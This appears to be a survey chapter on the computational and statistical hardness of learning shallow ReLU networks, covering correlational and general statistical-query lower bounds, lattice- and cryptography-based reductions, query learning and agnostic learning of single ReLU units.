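A general statistical query (SQ) algorithm can ask for the average of any bounded function φ(x, y). It can therefore transform the label first, for example by squaring it. This extra freedom is worth nothing if every label is +1 or −1, because then

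φ(x, y) = ½[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)] + ½y[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)].

The first term does not involve the label, and the second is a correlational query. For real-valued labels, the two models differ greatly.

### Eight units on a circle

The hard networks of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) are the alternating family from the previous section, with each unit paired with its opposite. This gives 2s units at equal steps around a full circle, or eight units at 45-degree steps for s = 4. Opposite units have the same output weight, and ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, so the network is

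F(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

At distance r from the origin, F is about −0.41r along the axes and +0.41r along the diagonals. A 45-degree rotation swaps the positive and negative units, so it changes the sign of F.

As the previous section showed, the even moments of this family vanish below order s. The odd ones vanish because opposite units cancel. With eight units, F is therefore uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below 4. For v = (1, 0), the sums Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·v)^m are as follows:

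- Degree 0: the four positive and four negative weights add up to 0.
- Degrees 1 and 3: opposite units cancel.
- Degree 2: 2(1 − 1/2 + 0 − 1/2) = 0.
- Degree 4: 2(1 − 1/4 + 0 − 1/4) = 1.

F itself is not zero. Its mean square is about 0.117, and the degree-4 part accounts for 45% of that.

For ReLU units, s must be even. With s = 3, the six alternating units are three units at 120 degrees to each other minus the three units with the opposite weight vectors. The section on recovering weights showed that these two sets of units sum to the same function, so their difference is zero. For sigmoid units, s must be odd.

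Increasing s does not make the network negligible. Its L2 norm is about 1.3/s, so scaling it to norm 1 makes the absolute values of the output weights add up to about 1.6s².

### Hiding the circle in a random plane

We now place F in some plane of the d-dimensional input space, so that the output does not depend on the other d − 2 directions. A learner that knows F exactly still has to find the plane.

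For unit vectors u and v, the average of h_m(u·x)h_m(v·x) is (u·v)^m, so high-degree polynomials along nearly perpendicular directions are almost uncorrelated. A similar bound holds for two copies of F in different planes. Let c be the largest cosine between a unit vector in one plane and a unit vector in the other. The degree-m parts of the two copies contribute at most c^m times their mean square to the correlation. Since F has no parts below degree s, the correlation is at most c^s when F is scaled to norm 1.

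In high dimensions, c is usually small. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. If we pick ten billion random planes in 10,000 dimensions, every pair will most likely have c below 0.1. With eight units, every pair of networks then has a correlation of at most 0.0001. The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses a family of 2^Ω(d^b) planes in which every pair has c at most of order d^(b − 1/2), for any fixed b between 0 and 1/2.

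Suppose the oracle answers every query with 0. This answer is valid unless the true correlation between q and the target exceeds τ in absolute value, so it excludes only the networks for which that happens. Let f₁, …, f_N be those networks, with signs reversed where necessary to make their correlations with q positive. If no two of them have a correlation above ρ in absolute value, then

Nτ < E[q(x) Σ fᵢ(x)] ≤ ‖Σ fᵢ‖ ≤ √(N + N²ρ),

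where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm and the middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It follows that N < 1/(τ² − ρ) whenever τ² > ρ. When ρ = 0, this is a case of Bessel's inequality, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses to explain such bounds.

In the example, each query with tolerance 0.015 excludes at most 8,000 of the ten billion planes, so the learner needs more than a million queries. It cannot stop while two networks remain, because two nearly uncorrelated networks of norm 1 are about 1.41 apart, so any hypothesis is at least 0.7 away from one of them.

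For networks of width k, this argument gives the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues that a CSQ algorithm needs either a query with tolerance d^(−Ω(k)) or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries to reach a small constant error. A learner that answers its queries by averaging examples needs d^Ω(k) examples in the first case and exponential time in the second. The proof does not rely on any unproven assumption about computational hardness. Diakonikolas and Kane's running time of (dk/ε)^O(k) nearly matches the bound.

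If we ignore the small constant b, ρ is about d^(−s/2), and a query precise enough to be useful takes about d^(s/2) examples. For 20 units in 10,000 dimensions, that is 10^20 examples.

### A construction from parities

Goel and colleagues independently proved a similar bound using different networks. They choose t of the d coordinates, where t has to be even for ReLU units. The network has 2^t units, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs on those coordinates. Each unit's direction is its pattern divided by √t, and its output weight is the product of the signs. For t = 2 and the first two coordinates, this gives

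(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2,

which is a circle of four alternating units.

Flipping the sign of any coordinate a network uses flips the sign of its output. If two networks use different sets of t coordinates, the first uses some coordinate that the second does not. Flipping that coordinate's sign flips the sign of the first network's output and leaves the second's unchanged, so the product of their outputs averages to exactly zero under any input distribution that stays the same when coordinates change sign. The argument for random planes instead uses the Gaussian distribution.

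The function's moments below degree t vanish because it is odd in each of t coordinates, but the drawback is that this takes 2^t units, while the circle needs only 2t. With 1,024 units, moments vanish below degree 10 in this construction and below degree 512 in the circle. Goel and colleagues therefore get a bound of d^Ω(log k) queries at tolerance d^(−Ω(log k)), whereas the exponent for the circle is proportional to k.

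They also prove a bound for classification, where the label is +1 or −1 with probabilities that depend on the network's output. With such labels, general queries have no advantage over correlational ones, as shown above, so the bound applies to all SQ algorithms.

### What transformed labels reveal

Both constructions need output weights of both signs, because the degree-2 matrix M of a positive network cannot vanish. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for positive weights that runs in polynomial time on correlational queries, so within this model positive networks are provably easier to learn than mixed ones. They add that the lower bound rules out an immediate extension of their algorithm to mixed signs.

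Algorithms that transform the labels are also exempt, and filtered PCA already has a better dependence on d than the bound allows. For the circle networks, squaring the labels is enough. If P is the matrix that projects onto the hidden plane, then

E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] = E[F²]·P.

This follows from writing F² as r²g², where g depends only on the angle. Since E[r²] = 2, we have E[F²] = 2E[g²]. For a unit vector v in the plane, E[r⁴] = 8 and the symmetry of g² give E[F²(v·x)²] = 8E[g²]/2 = 4E[g²]. Subtracting E[F²] leaves 2E[g²], which is E[F²] again. The matrix is zero outside the plane.

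Its top two eigenvectors therefore span the hidden plane. Estimating them takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, however many units are on the circle. The remaining problem is two-dimensional.

Noise that depends on the input can change the matrix, although independent noise does not. Zheng's assumption, E[y | x] = f(x), allows noise with variance 1 + (v·x)², where v is a unit vector unrelated to the network. Through the squared labels, this noise adds 2vvᵀ to the matrix, which can mislead the learner. Correlational averages remain correct under this noise.

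General queries can be even more powerful when there is no noise. Suppose the learner has a numbered list of the ten billion candidate networks. At almost every input, the candidates all give different outputs, so a single label identifies the target. The learner can query the average of one binary digit of the target's number, and 34 such queries determine the number. Evaluating each query means searching the list, so this algorithm is impractical, but it shows why counting queries cannot give a similar lower bound for general SQ algorithms here. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) credits Vempala and Wilmes with showing that such bounds might be impossible for real-valued networks.

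*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) measures how much transforming the label y helps when y depends on x only through one projection z = w·x, possibly with added randomness. The "information exponent" is the lowest degree m ≥ 1 at which E[y h_m(z)] is nonzero. The "generative exponent" is the lowest degree m ≥ 1 at which E[T(y)h_m(z)] is nonzero for some transformation T. It is never larger than the information exponent, because T can leave y unchanged.

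In one of their examples, y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The average label is zero at every input, so the information exponent is infinite and correlational queries give no information. But the average of y² at a given z is z², so the generative exponent is 2. If the generative exponent is g, polynomial-time SQ algorithms need about d^(g/2) examples, and Damian and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm that achieves this for g ≥ 2. They also construct smooth functions with arbitrarily large generative exponents, so transforming the label does not always make the problem easy.

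Damian and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to labels that depend on several directions. Their algorithm may find these directions in stages, using both the label and the directions already found. The "generative leap" is the highest degree that any stage needs. It is at most 2 for every continuous piecewise linear function, including every ReLU network. For a circle of 2s units, the corresponding number for algorithms that use only correlations is s.

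For a fixed network, a leap of 2 gives the sample size proportional to d mentioned in the previous section, but the constant factor can be very large. Damian and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the label

y = z₁² + … + z_{r−1}² + sign(z₁z₂…z_r).

The squares reveal the span of the first r − 1 directions, but the learner needs the directions themselves to use the product. Learning this label is conjectured to require a number of examples exponential in r. The label does not come from a ReLU network, but it shows why a small leap does not guarantee a running time polynomial in the number of units. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), it is still unknown whether mixed-sign ReLU networks without constant terms can be learned in fully polynomial time.

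### Consequences for gradient training

The lower bound applies to gradient descent on squared loss for any model and any initialisation. Each step makes one query per weight, so a larger model helps only if the number of weights times the number of steps is exponential in a power of d. The bound assumes that gradients have errors larger than d^(−Ω(k)) and that the learner can rely on nothing about those errors except their size. It also concerns target networks whose units are designed to cancel, so it does not imply that gradient descent fails on typical networks.

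Goel and colleagues tested gradient descent on their own hard networks. In one experiment, the target had 256 ReLU units and 14 inputs. They trained a network with 1,280 units on 6,000 examples, and its training error fell close to zero while its test error stayed high. The examples contained enough information to do better. The target uses only 8 of the 14 inputs, so a program designed for this construction could try all 3,003 possible sets of inputs.

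Ordinary training can also depend on the labels in ways that correlational queries cannot. If gradient descent uses the same example twice, the first step changes the weights by an amount that depends on y. The second gradient multiplies y by a function of the new weights, so it contains terms in y². Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Damian and colleagues (2025) cite several papers showing that the generative exponent determines how well SGD learns functions of one projection when it reuses examples. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that changing the learning rate can also change whether the information exponent or the generative exponent applies to SGD.

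Changing the loss function is another way to transform the label. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) considers a loss ℓ(y − h(x)) early in training, when h(x) is small. The gradient then multiplies a function of x by approximately ℓ′(y). For squared loss, ℓ′(y) is proportional to y, but other losses give other transformations. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) studies targets with several directions and assumes that one transformation reveals all of them at degree 2. Squaring the label does this for the circle networks.

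The power of SGD also depends on the precision of its gradients. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that SGD can simulate any learning algorithm that uses examples if its gradients are precise enough for the batch size. With coarser gradients and large enough batches, it can do no more than an SQ algorithm. The simulation requires a model built for the purpose, so it does not show that standard networks learn the hard examples. But it makes a lower bound for all forms of SGD very hard to prove. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional bound of this kind would imply P ≠ NP.

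## Hardness for every efficient algorithm

The lower bound for correlational queries covers only one type of algorithm. An unconditional bound for every polynomial-time algorithm would prove that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could find a small network that fits a sample in polynomial time, and by the counting argument in the first section that network would predict well. Researchers therefore assume that some other problem is hard and prove that learning these networks is at least as hard.

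Such a proof, called a reduction, gives a procedure that turns an instance of the other problem into training examples, runs the learner on them, and uses the resulting hypothesis to solve the instance. A fast learner would therefore give a fast solution to a problem that cryptographers believe has none. The procedure doesn't depend on how the learner works, so the proof covers learners that use the examples in any way and output any hypothesis that is quick to evaluate.

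Assuming only that P ≠ NP is probably not enough to prove hardness for improper learners. Goel and colleagues, whose NP-hardness result appeared in the first section, point out that such a proof would imply the collapse of the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The proofs below therefore rely on stronger assumptions, mostly from cryptography.

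### One hidden layer, biases and a little noise

Li and colleagues study networks whose units have constant terms, usually called biases:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Li and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm could weakly learn all one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of width k, where k grows faster than √(d log d), then a quantum computer could approximate shortest lattice vectors in polynomial time. Weak learning only means predicting slightly better than a constant. In their setting, the inputs are standard Gaussian, the output weights can have both signs, and the labels carry independent Gaussian noise, which can be as small as any chosen inverse polynomial in d, such as 1/d¹⁰.

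A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of d linearly independent vectors. In the plane, for example, (4, 1) and (7, 2) generate every point with integer coordinates. This lattice contains 2·(4, 1) − (7, 2) = (1, 0), which is much shorter than either starting vector. In hundreds of dimensions, finding such short vectors seems to be very hard.

The decision version of this problem, GapSVP, is to decide whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length t or at least α times as long as t. The problem gets easier as α grows, and the LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász (1982) solves it in polynomial time when α is exponential in d. The hardness theorem depends on a 2009 conjecture by Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves GapSVP for any polynomial α.

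### Hiding a direction in remainders

The reduction goes through a problem called Continuous Learning with Errors (CLWE). Choose a random unit vector w and keep it secret. For each Gaussian input x, compute γw·x for some large number γ, add a little Gaussian noise, and keep only the remainder modulo 1. The label is thus

z = γw·x + noise (mod 1), with −1/2 ≤ z < 1/2.

For γ = 20 and w·x = 0.737, the product is 14.74 and the label is about −0.26. The task is to distinguish a list of such pairs (x, z) from a list in which every z is uniformly random and independent of x. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that if γ ≥ 2√d and the noise is an inverse polynomial in d, a polynomial-time algorithm for this task gives a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial α.

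To turn CLWE into a regression problem, let φ be a function with period 1 and slopes between −1 and 1. Because φ has period 1, taking the remainder does not change its value, so φ(z) equals φ(γw·x) up to an error no larger than the noise in z. Song, Zadik and Bruna used this observation in 2021 to prove hardness under adversarial noise. Their result is for adversarial noise because the error depends on x in a complicated way and only its size is bounded.

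Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If σ is much larger than the existing error, the sum is almost indistinguishable from pure Gaussian noise. If the noise in z has standard deviation s, the distributions of one example with and without the original error differ by at most s/(σ√(2π)) in total variation distance, which bounds the difference in the probability of any event. For a million examples with σ = 0.01 and s = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound for the whole sample is 0.004, so the learner would behave almost exactly as it does with Gaussian noise. CLWE remains hard for any inverse-polynomial s, so the reduction can make s small enough for the number of examples the learner needs.

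Suppose now that a learner beats the best constant prediction by ε in squared error. The reduction uses it to solve CLWE as follows:

1. Replace every label z by φ(z) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Give some of the examples to the learner, which returns a hypothesis h.
3. Measure the squared error of h on the remaining examples.
4. Generate new examples with uniformly random z, process their labels in the same way, and measure the squared error of h on them.
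5. If the first error is smaller than the second by at least ε/5, answer that there is a hidden direction. Otherwise, answer that the labels are random.

If the original labels were random, steps 3 and 4 measure the same quantity, so the two errors nearly agree. If there was a hidden direction, h predicts the remaining examples better than a constant does, but it cannot beat a constant on the random examples, because their labels are independent of x. The reduction does not need to find w, so a learner that beats a constant only slightly is enough.

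### A triangle wave made of ReLUs

The remaining step is to write φ(γw·x) as a ReLU network. Li and colleagues choose a triangle wave that rises from −1/4 to 1/4 with slope 1 and then falls back with slope −1. A ReLU unit changes the slope at one point, so a sum of units can make the wave turn wherever it needs to. Two periods take six units:

T(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − 2 ReLU(t + 3/4) + 2 ReLU(t + 1/4) − 2 ReLU(t − 1/4) + 2 ReLU(t − 3/4) − ReLU(t − 1).

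The first unit starts the wave at t = −1 with slope 1. The second changes the slope to −1 at t = −3/4, the third changes it back to 1 at t = −1/4, and so on. The last unit ends the wave at t = 1, after which all the slopes cancel and T stays at zero. For example, T(−3/4) = 1/4, T(0) = 0 and T(1/4) = 5/4 − 2 + 1 = 1/4.

In general, 4R + 2 units match the triangle wave exactly between −R and R. The network and the wave differ only when γw·x falls outside this interval, which is very rare if R is several times γ. An approximation with a small error everywhere might not have been enough, because the added Gaussian noise would also have had to hide that error. In 100 dimensions, γ can be 2√100 = 20. Setting R = 100 takes 402 units and extends the interval five standard deviations each way, so γw·x falls outside it about once in 1.7 million draws. For the proof, R has to grow slightly faster than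 γ√(log d), so that the probability of leaving the interval shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. This gives the width in the theorem.

Only w is secret in this construction, and the learner may know γ, all the biases and all the output weights. Always predicting zero has a squared error of about 1/48, or 0.021, and under the lattice conjecture no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better. With unlimited time, a learner could try a fine grid of directions and keep the one that fits.

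Moment methods fail because the wave oscillates quickly. The average of cos(2πγw·x) is exp(−2π²γ²), which is below 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰ for γ = 20. The low-order Hermite moments of an endless triangle wave are similarly tiny, too small to detect with any feasible number of samples.

This does not contradict the recovery theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, which also allows biases and output weights of both signs. They assume linearly independent hidden vectors, while here every hidden vector is parallel to w. The hardness theorem also requires the width to grow with d, so it does not rule out fast algorithms for a fixed number of units.

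Li and colleagues extend the theorem to much smaller noise. For example, if the noise has standard deviation 2^(−d^(1/3)), a learner for somewhat wider networks would solve GapSVP in n dimensions with α = 2^O(√n). LLL needs α = 2^O(n), and no known polynomial-time algorithm gets close to 2^O(√n). The case of exponentially small or no noise remains open, and lattice algorithms such as LLL may even help the learner there. Song, Zadik and Bruna used LLL to learn a single cosine unit when the noise is exponentially small, although the method fails with more noise.

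### Why the biases matter

On many input distributions, a bias adds no generality, because one can treat it as the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1. This is impossible with standard Gaussian inputs, because every coordinate varies.

A network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every c ≥ 0, so it is linear along every ray from the origin. The triangle wave T lacks this property, since T(1/4) = 1/4 but T(1/2) = 0.

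Suppose we try to use a Gaussian coordinate g in place of the constant 1, so that each bias bᵢ becomes bᵢg. For g > 0, the network then computes

g·T(γw·x/g).

This is still a triangle wave in w·x, with height and period proportional to g. To produce labels for this network, the reduction would need γw·x modulo g, but CLWE gives it only modulo 1.

Substituting the length of a Gaussian vector for a bias would take a second hidden layer. This length is nearly constant in high dimensions (for d = 10,000, it is about 100, with a standard deviation of 0.7), and a sum of many units without biases can approximate a multiple of it. But any units that use this sum as a bias would have to be in a later layer than the units that compute it.

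Networks without biases may still be hard to learn, even though this proof fails for them. As Diakonikolas and colleagues noted in October 2026, it is still unknown whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for these networks when the output weights have both signs.

The proof also requires output weights of both signs. Zheng notes that every positive network without biases is convex. Positive networks with biases are also convex, because each unit is still convex. A convex function cannot rise and then fall along a line, so no positive network can produce a triangle wave.

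### Two hidden layers without noise

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* proves that with a second hidden layer, learning is hard even without noise. The proof is for Gaussian inputs and uses a reduction from Learning with Rounding. In this problem, the secret is a vector w of integers modulo q, and each input x is another such vector. The label is the remainder of w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p < q levels. With q = 16 and p = 4, a remainder of 13 becomes level 3. The rounding discards information, much as noise would, but it is a fixed function that a network can compute exactly.

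These inputs are discrete, so the proof has to convert them to Gaussian ones. In the simplest case, x is a string of bits. The reduction replaces each 1 with the absolute value of a standard normal variable and each 0 with the negative of such a value, which gives a standard Gaussian vector. The target network has to recover the bits from the signs. The sign function jumps at zero and a ReLU network is continuous, so the network uses a steep ramp instead. A coordinate on the ramp does not give a clear bit, so another part of the network detects such coordinates and sets the output to zero. The reduction can also compute this part, so it can label the Gaussian examples without knowing w. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi introduced the method in 2021 for networks with three hidden layers, and the 2022 paper reduced the number to two.

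The same conversion gives an unconditional lower bound for general SQ algorithms. Unlike in the previous section's example, a single label does not identify the target, because any two of the networks in this proof agree on a substantial fraction of inputs.

The cryptographic version assumes that Learning with Rounding takes more than quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly stronger than the usual assumption. For the parameters in the proof, no one has derived the hardness of this problem from that of standard lattice problems when the number of examples can be any polynomial. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (November 2026) does use the hardness of worst-case lattice problems, to prove hardness for two hidden layers without noise when the inputs are uniform on a finite grid. The result also covers quantum learners that receive ordinary examples, but it does not settle the question for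 a single hidden layer without biases.

### Other input distributions

Learning a network with one hidden layer can be hard even without noise if the inputs need not be Gaussian. A single unit without a bias is still easy to learn, because each positive label gives an equation w·x = y, each zero label gives an inequality w·x ≤ 0, and linear programming finds a w that satisfies them all. With two units, the learner also has to work out which units are on for each example. Goel and colleagues proved NP-hardness for every fixed number of units k ≥ 2, even if a network with positive output weights fits the data perfectly and the learner may use negative ones.

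That result applies only to proper learners. To rule out improper learners on arbitrary inputs, one can use the region where a positive network outputs zero. If the units have biases, this region is the set where wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every i, which is an intersection of k half-spaces. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a theorem that, under lattice assumptions, no efficient learner can predict membership in an intersection of n^c half-spaces in n dimensions, for any constant c > 0. The theorem's hard inputs come from an encryption scheme.

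Daniely and Vardi (2020) showed in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* that such networks can be hard to learn even without unusual weights, if the input distribution is arbitrary. They draw the hidden weights at random, for example from a normal distribution, set every output weight to 1, and clip the network's output to lie between 0 and 1. An adversary chooses the input distribution after seeing the weights. About log² n units in n dimensions are enough to make learning hard for most choices of weights.

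Daniely and Vardi's assumption concerns random K-SAT formulas, which are lists of randomly chosen conditions on n true-or-false variables, with K variables in each condition. A long enough list almost certainly has no solution. They assume that for lists whose length is any given power of n, there is a K for which no efficient algorithm can distinguish random lists from lists that have a solution.

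So no property shared by most random weight matrices is enough to make learning easy on every input distribution. Random hidden vectors in this setting are almost perpendicular, so good conditioning alone is not enough. The 2026 algorithms for positive networks also depend on Gaussian inputs.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, study a less adversarial setting, in which an adversary chooses the weights and a small random perturbation then changes every one of them. The perturbation usually removes exact linear dependence, and the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues can learn such one-hidden-layer networks from Gaussian inputs in polynomial time. Learning is hard, however, for a different input distribution and a network that also applies a ReLU to its final output, if "local pseudorandom generators" exist. In this distribution, each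 coordinate is 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise, plus a little Gaussian noise. A local pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a much longer one that looks random to every efficient algorithm, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. With one more hidden layer, the same assumption implies hardness even for Gaussian inputs and perturbed weights.

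| Result | Hidden layers | Inputs | Weights | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one, with label noise | Gaussian | chosen by the proof, with a random direction | GapSVP is hard for quantum computers |
| *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning* | two | Gaussian | chosen by the proof | Learning with Rounding is hard |
| *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning* | one | uniform bits | chosen by the proof | Learning with Rounding is hard |
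| *Information Loss Is All You Need* | two | uniform on a finite grid | chosen by the proof | worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Goel and colleagues | one, proper learners only | arbitrary | arbitrary | P ≠ NP |
| Daniely and Vardi | one, with clipped output | arbitrary | random | random K-SAT is hard |
| Daniely and colleagues | one, with a ReLU at the output | perturbed bits | perturbed | local pseudorandom generators exist |
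| Daniely and colleagues | two, with a ReLU at the output | Gaussian | perturbed | local pseudorandom generators exist |

### When the learner can choose the inputs

All these results assume that the learner receives random examples. If it can query the network at inputs it chooses, the triangle-wave network becomes easy to learn. The network's slope at almost any point inside the interval is γw or −γw. Without noise, the learner can measure this slope with d + 1 queries, one at a starting point and one after a small step from it along each coordinate. Random examples are too far apart for this. In 100 dimensions, two Gaussian inputs are typically about 14 apart, while the wave completes a full period over a distance of 0.05 along w.

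A general network has many different slopes, so the learner has to find where they change. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) follows the network's output along a random line. The output is piecewise linear, and each unit normally produces one kink. When the line crosses a kink, the gradient in the full input space changes by the unit's hidden vector multiplied by its output weight, up to sign. The learner can recover this vector, and then the bias, by measuring the gradient on both sides of the kink.

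Finding the kinks is the difficult part. Earlier methods used binary search, comparing the slope at the middle of an interval with the slopes at its ends. This can fail even in one dimension. Consider

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ).

This function is zero except for a small triangular bump between a and a + δ. Until binary search tests a point inside the bump, every slope it finds is zero, which doesn't show which half contains the bump. Finding the bump takes about 1/δ queries.

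The bump is only δ/2 high, so missing a very narrow one hardly affects the L2 error if the weights are bounded. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that kinks are too close together to distinguish only when some units are nearly the same, and that a much smaller network can then replace those units. Their algorithm divides the line into short equal intervals and measures the gradient in the middle of each. It treats every difference between two gradients as a possible unit and uses linear regression to find the output weights.

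The algorithm works for any one-hidden-layer ReLU network, and its running time is polynomial in all the parameters, including bounds on the weights and biases. The bounds on the weights are necessary because the bump, when multiplied by δ^(−3/2), keeps a roughly constant L2 norm as δ shrinks but still takes about 1/δ queries to find.

*Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) uses the Fourier transform instead of relying on kinks. It studies functions of the form Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·x), where the vᵢ are unit vectors and each σᵢ can be any function of bounded slope, such as the ReLU. The Fourier transform describes a function as a combination of waves, each with its own direction and frequency. Since σᵢ(vᵢ·x) varies only along vᵢ, all its waves lie on the line through the origin in direction vᵢ. The Fourier transform of the sum is therefore concentrated on a few of these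 lines, one for each vᵢ.

Liu's algorithm searches for these lines by estimating how much of the transform lies in a large region, discarding regions with almost none, and dividing the rest into smaller ones. In practice, the function must fade out far from the origin for the transform to exist, which widens each line into a thin tube. The method tolerates small errors in the answers and works even when there are more directions than input dimensions. It requires a minimum angle between the directions, and the computation it needs grows polynomially as that angle shrinks. Parallel units can share one σᵢ, so the whole triangle wave counts as a single direction.

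The algorithm approximates the function at every point in a chosen ball. It also recovers, up to sign, each direction whose σᵢ is not close to linear in that ball. Linear terms are excluded because many different sets of directions can produce the same linear function. The signs are ambiguous for the same reason as in the section on recovering weights.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, deeper ReLU networks of some fixed depth are hard to learn even with queries, where the learner chooses the inputs. The proof uses networks that compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm, even one that chooses the inputs. Finding the smallest depth at which learning with queries becomes hard is closely related to an old open question about how shallow a circuit for pseudorandom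 functions can be.

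## Labels that no network in the class fits

The learning algorithms described so far assume that the average label at each input is the output of some network in the class. The agnostic model drops this assumption and compares the learner's error with that of the best-fitting network in the class. Probably no polynomial-time algorithm can match that error, even for a single ReLU unit, so most results only guarantee an error within some factor of it.

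### Noise averages out, but model error does not

Write g(x) = E[y | x] for the average label at x, pick a network f from the class, and call e = g − f the model error. The Hermite moment of the labels is then

E[y H_m(x)] = c_m Σ aᵢuᵢ^⊗m + E[e(x) H_m(x)].

As before, the noise around g averages out as the number of examples grows, but the second term on the right does not change. Its size is at most the L2 norm of e in any dimension. However, the learner has to divide by c_m to estimate the sum over units, and Zheng's bound on the resulting bias grows like m^(5/4).

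For example, suppose the model error is e(x) = −0.01h₈(v·x), where v is perpendicular to all the hidden directions of f. The order-8 moment is then the same as if f had an extra unit in direction v with output weight 0.34. Adding that unit to f would change the predictions by 0.24 in L2 distance, although f is only 0.01 away from g. A model error can also hide a real unit by cancelling its moment.

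This is why papers treat independent noise as a minor extension of the noise-free case. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) say that extending their algorithm to handle it is straightforward, with an overhead polynomial in the noise level, but their theorem does not cover arbitrary labels.

### Splitting the risk

The risk of a hypothesis h is its average squared error on the labels. The formula from the first section still splits it into two parts, with g in place of f:

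E(y − h(x))² = V + E(g(x) − h(x))².

Here V is the average squared noise around g, which no hypothesis can reduce. If A is the smallest squared L2 distance from g to any network in the class, the lowest risk within the class is opt = V + A.

Suppose the class is positive networks with two units and total output weight at most 1, and let

g(x) = ½ReLU(x₁) + ½ReLU(x₂) + 0.1h₃(x₃),

with noise of variance 0.25. The last term is uncorrelated with every ReLU unit, because c₃ = 0, so no network in the class can reduce it. The best network is the sum of the first two terms, with A = 0.01 and opt = 0.26.

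A learner that guarantees a risk of at most 2·opt may return a hypothesis with risk 0.52, which is worse than the risk of 0.43 from always predicting 0.40. A guarantee of V + 2A would require a risk of at most 0.27, which no constant prediction can meet. When labels are noisy and the model is nearly right, it matters a great deal whether the approximation factor multiplies both V and A or only A.

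### Matching the best single unit

Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans proved in *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019) that finding a ReLU unit with risk at most opt + ε is as hard as learning sparse parities with noise. In the parity problem, each input is a random string of d signs, +1 or −1. The label is the product of the signs in k secret positions, flipped with some fixed probability below 1/2. The task is to find those positions. The best algorithm they cite takes about d^(0.8k) time, and they assume that the exponent must grow in proportion to k.

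The reduction works as follows:

1. Multiply every sign by the absolute value of a fresh standard normal variable. This makes the input a standard Gaussian vector with the same signs. Change the labels from −1 and +1 to 0 and 1.
2. For each position j, delete coordinate j from all the inputs and run the ReLU learner on what remains.
3. Measure the risk of the resulting unit on fresh examples. If it is no better than the best unit could do on random labels, conclude that j is one of the secret positions.

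If j is secret, the remaining coordinates are independent of the label, because the missing sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The best unit then has a risk of ½ − 1/(4π), or about 0.42. If j is not secret, all k secret coordinates remain, and a unit that gives them equal weight is slightly correlated with their parity. Without label flips, this correlation is about 0.17 for k = 2 and 0.005 for k = 6. Goel and colleagues prove that it is at least 2^(−O(k)) when k is 2, 6, 10 and so on.

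A learner with ε of about 2^(−O(k)) can detect the difference, so k can be proportional to log(1/ε). Under the parity assumption, the learner needs time d^Ω(log(1/ε)). The reduction requires the learner to output a ReLU unit, because an improper learner could always predict ½, which has a risk of 0.25 in both cases and so doesn't distinguish them. The result holds for gradient descent without the parity assumption, because gradient descent is a statistical query algorithm and such algorithms provably cannot learn parities efficiently.

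An algorithm can match the best unit with more time. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gave the first proper algorithm that does so. The paper develops the method for half-spaces, where the label is the sign of a linear function, and the running time in that case is d^poly(1/ε). The algorithm fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels, keeps the few directions in which the polynomial varies most, and searches a grid within their span.

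### Coming within a constant factor

In the same 2019 paper, Goel and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm with risk O(opt^(2/3)) + ε. It converts the labels to binary ones and runs an existing half-space learner on them. A rough calculation explains the exponent. Call a label positive if it exceeds a threshold t, and suppose the best unit has a weight vector of length one. The binary labels can disagree with the unit's half-space where the unit's output is between 0 and t, or where the label differs from that output by more than t. The first case covers a fraction of about t of the inputs, and the second covers at most opt/t². The two fractions are equal at t = opt^(1/3), so the half-space learner finds the weight vector's direction to within an angle of about opt^(1/3). The squared error is proportional to the square of this angle, which gives opt^(2/3).

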